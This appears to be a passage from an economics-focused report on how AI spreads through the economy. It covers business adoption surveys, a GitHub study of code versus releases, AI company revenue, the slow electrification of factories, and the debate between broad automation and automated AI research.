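The main reply is that better AI research could also produce systems that learn from less. People show that this is possible. They reach adulthood on a tiny fraction of the text that a leading model trains on, and they learn to negotiate without an archive of successful negotiations to study. Finding methods that need fewer examples, or that cope with vague and delayed feedback, is itself AI research, so automated researchers could work on it. A system that learned as quickly as a good apprentice would need some weeks in a workplace rather than a vast record of other people's work.

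Reed answers that past gains in efficiency came mostly from better data, and that learning efficiently from data does not help when there are no data. He also thinks isolated researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This is his best point, but a laboratory has many problems its models have not seen, such as new games and unfamiliar gadgets like Mollick's keyboard. Researchers could measure which method learns these fastest, though they could not be sure that the same method would learn to run a company. A method that needs few examples might also need so much computing power for each one that it would save no time.

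Results since Reed wrote in May 2026 are mixed. Agents have improved quickly on freelance projects and do best at design, audio and advertising, fields where he would expect little practice material. But companies may have bought or built such material, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have. Agents still did badly on the finance and law tasks in the GDPx test, as he would predict.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* offers a different explanation for uneven skills. Its author expects a year or two in which public models are much worse than they could be at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best staff are working on that research. Automation would then arrive more abruptly for a teacher or novelist than for an AI researcher. If neglect explains the weak areas, they could improve quickly once a laboratory worked on them, whereas if Reed is right, they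 will improve only as fast as companies can put models to work and learn from the results.

He claims that superintelligence needs an economy to learn in. Adoption is therefore a cause of progress as well as a result of it, and the pace depends partly on how quickly firms let AI in. He suggests that AI companies may take over whole industries one at a time to get the practice they need, or pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He still thinks a normal world has almost no chance of surviving the next 50 years.

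### Counting the firms that use AI

The longest-running American figures on business use of AI come from a Census Bureau survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

The share of firms that said they used AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from December to early May, so most of the increase came after that. Firms also predicted their own use fairly accurately. TechInformed (2026) reports on a government study in which just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months,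 and just over 21% were.

The Bureau has changed its question twice, so comparisons over longer periods can mislead. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. Much of that jump probably came from the new wording. The share has since risen to 40.7% with the same question.

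In October 2026, after a presidential order to rename the technology, the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that the technology was previously called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small fall in yes answers is not good evidence that adoption has stalled.

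### Users, hours and reorganised work

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. This headline figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighted by number of employees, the share was 32%. Surveys of workers give higher figures, partly because people use chatbots at work even when their employer hasn't adopted them. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

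Surveys of executives find even higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026).

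| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees, early autumn 2026 | Used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| The same, with 250 or more employees | Used AI in the past two weeks | 40.7% |
| US individuals, November 2025 | Used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Executives in four countries | Their firm uses AI | 69% |
| Respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
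| The same | Their organisation is scaling AI across the enterprise | 44% |
| The same | AI has had a positive effect on profit | 37% |

Someone could cite the fifth row to show that AI is spreading at record speed, or the first row to show the opposite. Both are probably accurate answers to different questions, but neither measures how much of the work AI does.

If 70 of a firm's 100 employees use AI for an hour and a half a week, the average among the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, then 70% of its staff use AI. But they use it for only 105 of the 4,000 hours the staff work a week, or 2.6%. If AI halves the time those tasks take, it saves another 105 hours, so the firm could produce at most about 2.6% more. It might produce nothing more if employees spend the saved time writing longer emails. The surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%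 over three years, and nine in ten said it had made no difference so far to employment or productivity.

Hours of use can also understate how much AI a firm uses. A firm whose software sends every customer complaint to a model may use a lot of AI while its employees spend no time typing questions. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets software call Claude directly, consisted of handing tasks over to Claude, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude website.

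Far fewer firms have reorganised their work. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, October 2026) described a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses. Of these, 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who have taken a bank's business course are probably more eager than most owners to adopt AI, so the share among all small businesses may be lower than 15%. In the Census Bureau working paper, only 2% of firms reported that AI had led them to cut jobs.

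AI use also varies by place and task. Appel and colleagues found that in August 2025, Israel's share of Claude use was seven times its share of the world's working-age population, while Nigeria's was a fifth of its population share. Programming made up 36% of Claude use worldwide and more than half in India. These figures cover one company's customers and are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about AI use as a whole. But they show why average use is a poor guide to use in any particular trade.

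### More code, fewer releases

AI's economic effects should appear first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They measured output at each stage between typing code and publishing software.

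| Stage | Output with all three generations of AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage, because people still decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for users. He and colleagues found the same bottleneck at review in a company that had doubled its output. Demirer and colleagues also estimated σ, which measures how well AI's output can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage, at 0.25. That is well below the 0.61 that Tadepalli had to borrow for his model of AI research. In his formula, 0.25 would limit research to 2.5 times what the staff could do alone when AI does half the tasks, and to about 8.5 times when it does 80%. The estimate comes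 from publishing software, so it is only a hint that the bottleneck in AI research may be tight.

New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially on Apple's App Store and the store for Google's Chrome browser. But total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

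The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the gain. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI agents. Such tools never appear in an app store. They may save a firm money while reducing a software company's sales, so their effect on measured economic output could be small or even negative for a time.

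### What customers pay

Revenue is the best evidence that AI's effects are arriving faster than the surveys suggest. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025. By late September 2026 it was more than three times as much, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). These figures all scale up recent sales to a full year, and neither of the 2026 figures comes from audited accounts.

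If the reports are right, the two companies together sell about $135 billion of AI a year. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research and development (R&D), and the country invests about $5 trillion a year in capital such as buildings and machines, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. AI sales are still small beside those sums, but no longer tiny. They also understate how fast use is growing, because the price of AI has been falling about 13-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the same spending buys far more than it did a year ago.

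Revenue can grow quickly while the typical executive spends an hour and a half a week with AI, because a few customers buy most of it. A programmer whose agents run all night uses more computing than a department asking a chatbot for summaries. Customers also pay for experiments, some of which fail. But they can stop paying more easily than a factory owner could return a generator, so continued growth at this pace would be hard to explain if most of them were getting no benefit. Such growth is weaker evidence that customers have reorganised their work, which is how earlier technologies produced their biggest gains.

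### Why factories took so long

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David (1990) answered him with the history of electricity. David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, and that the share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) put it at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. Devine called this perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use, even though electrification is the standard example of slow adoption.

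*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how factories moved from steam engines to electric motors. A steam engine drove a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners at first kept the shafts and belts and attached motors to sections of them, which is called group drive. The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them. Owners could build on a single storey, put machines in the order the work required, and change one department without stopping the rest. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year before 1919 and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

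The delay had several causes. Old steam-powered factories still worked, so replacing them early would have lost money. Cheap power from large regional utilities arrived only after about 1914. Few people knew how to design a good electric factory, and *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David on the need to build up a body of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers, plant by plant. Labour was also cheaper until the First World War, when mass immigration from Europe stopped. New laws kept immigration low afterwards, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour.

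Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of electrification for the last of their four stages, in which organisations adapt. David (1989) was more careful about what that history could prove, writing that his comparison between computers and dynamos would have many limitations if taken very literally.

If the share of US firms using AI keeps rising as it did between November 2025 and October 2026, it will reach half in late 2029. That pace can't be compared directly with the factories' two decades, because David measured the share of power that came from electric motors, not the share of factories that had one. A plant with one electric motor and a hundred belts would count as a user in the Census Bureau's survey but would hardly affect David's figure. The closest measure today would be the share of work that AI does, which is far lower than the share of firms using it.

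### Could AI shorten the delay?

The best reason to expect a shorter delay this time is that AI, unlike the factories' electric motors, might be able to do part of the work of redesigning the workplaces that adopt it.

Of the causes of slow change, the shortage of experts is the one AI could reduce most. In a note to their report, Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI may speed up its own spread by working out how to use new technology, as skilled workers did in the past. Factories' switch to electricity depended on a limited number of architects, who had to learn on real buildings. But if an AI agent learned how to reorganise one insurer's invoicing, a company could copy the agent and send it to a thousand other insurers.

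AI could also make old software less of an obstacle by making it cheaper to rewrite. But firms also need to gather the information that a model requires, which may be spread over old databases, email and employees' memories. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will need to do costly work on their data before they can use AI for complex tasks. Agents can help to move the data, but if a firm has three different customer lists, someone still has to know which is correct.

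Other delays don't come from a lack of skill. An AI consultant can produce an excellent plan in an afternoon, and the plan can still wait two years for a regulator's approval. Starting afresh may be a way around such delays, as in the 1920s, when factory owners gained most by building new plants instead of altering old ones. New firms built around agents might gain in the same way, but they would still have to win customers and, in fields such as medicine and banking, get licences.

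AI that can do the reorganising would therefore shorten the delay by different amounts in different industries. It would help most where the obstacle is working out what to do, as in software or marketing, and least where the obstacle is getting permission. Most of the evidence so far comes from AI that could advise on reorganisation but not carry it out, so today's adoption rates are weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

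### Broad automation or automated research?

In an Epoch AI essay on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett say they think the debate focuses too much on research of every kind. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They estimate that R&D caused only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American output per hour from 1988 to 2022. About half the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and some of the rest from better management and learning on the job.

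They add that 1% more labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. On these figures, doubling labour would raise output by about 52%, and doubling R&D by about 9%. Even if all productivity growth came from research, an assumption they reject, R&D would have about half the effect of labour.

Their figures also support the other side. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so doubling all labour would take about 20 times as many AI workers as doubling R&D labour, for about six times the gain. Each AI worker would add roughly three times as much in research as elsewhere, at least at first. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the R&D figure covers laboratories and equipment as well as staff. Research may be the best use of capable AI workers while they are scarce, and broad automation would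 matter more once they are plentiful.

Erdil and Barnett reply that whoever pays for research captures only part of its benefit, so companies will sell AI for work other than research. This argument applies less to AI companies' own research, which can give them a better model to sell within months.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that full automation of research will come late, because researchers do much more than reason. Medical scientists, for example, handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and operate microscopes. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of the 14 tasks in an official description of the job required abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important did. They expect that by the time AI can do all of this work, it will have automated a large share of ordinary jobs.

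This reasoning is persuasive for medicine but much weaker for AI research, which involves no such physical work. The order of events so far also counts against applying it to AI research, since Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, while about three quarters of American firms had not reported using AI. But AI research is still far from fully automated, so the strict form of the prediction could still come true.

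Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as now, or more, but that waves of job losses across many industries would come first. Australia's statistics agency has begun asking employers how AI affects their job vacancies. In August 2026, 3.8% of businesses said AI had reduced their vacancies, 0.6% said it had increased them and about 82% said it had made no difference, according to Information Age's *AI is reducing job vacancies in these Australian industries* (2026). About 8% expected it to reduce their vacancies over the following year. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the share reporting fewer vacancies should climb steeply before growth takes off, giving the public a warning it would not get in *AI 2027*, where the decisive steps happen inside one company.
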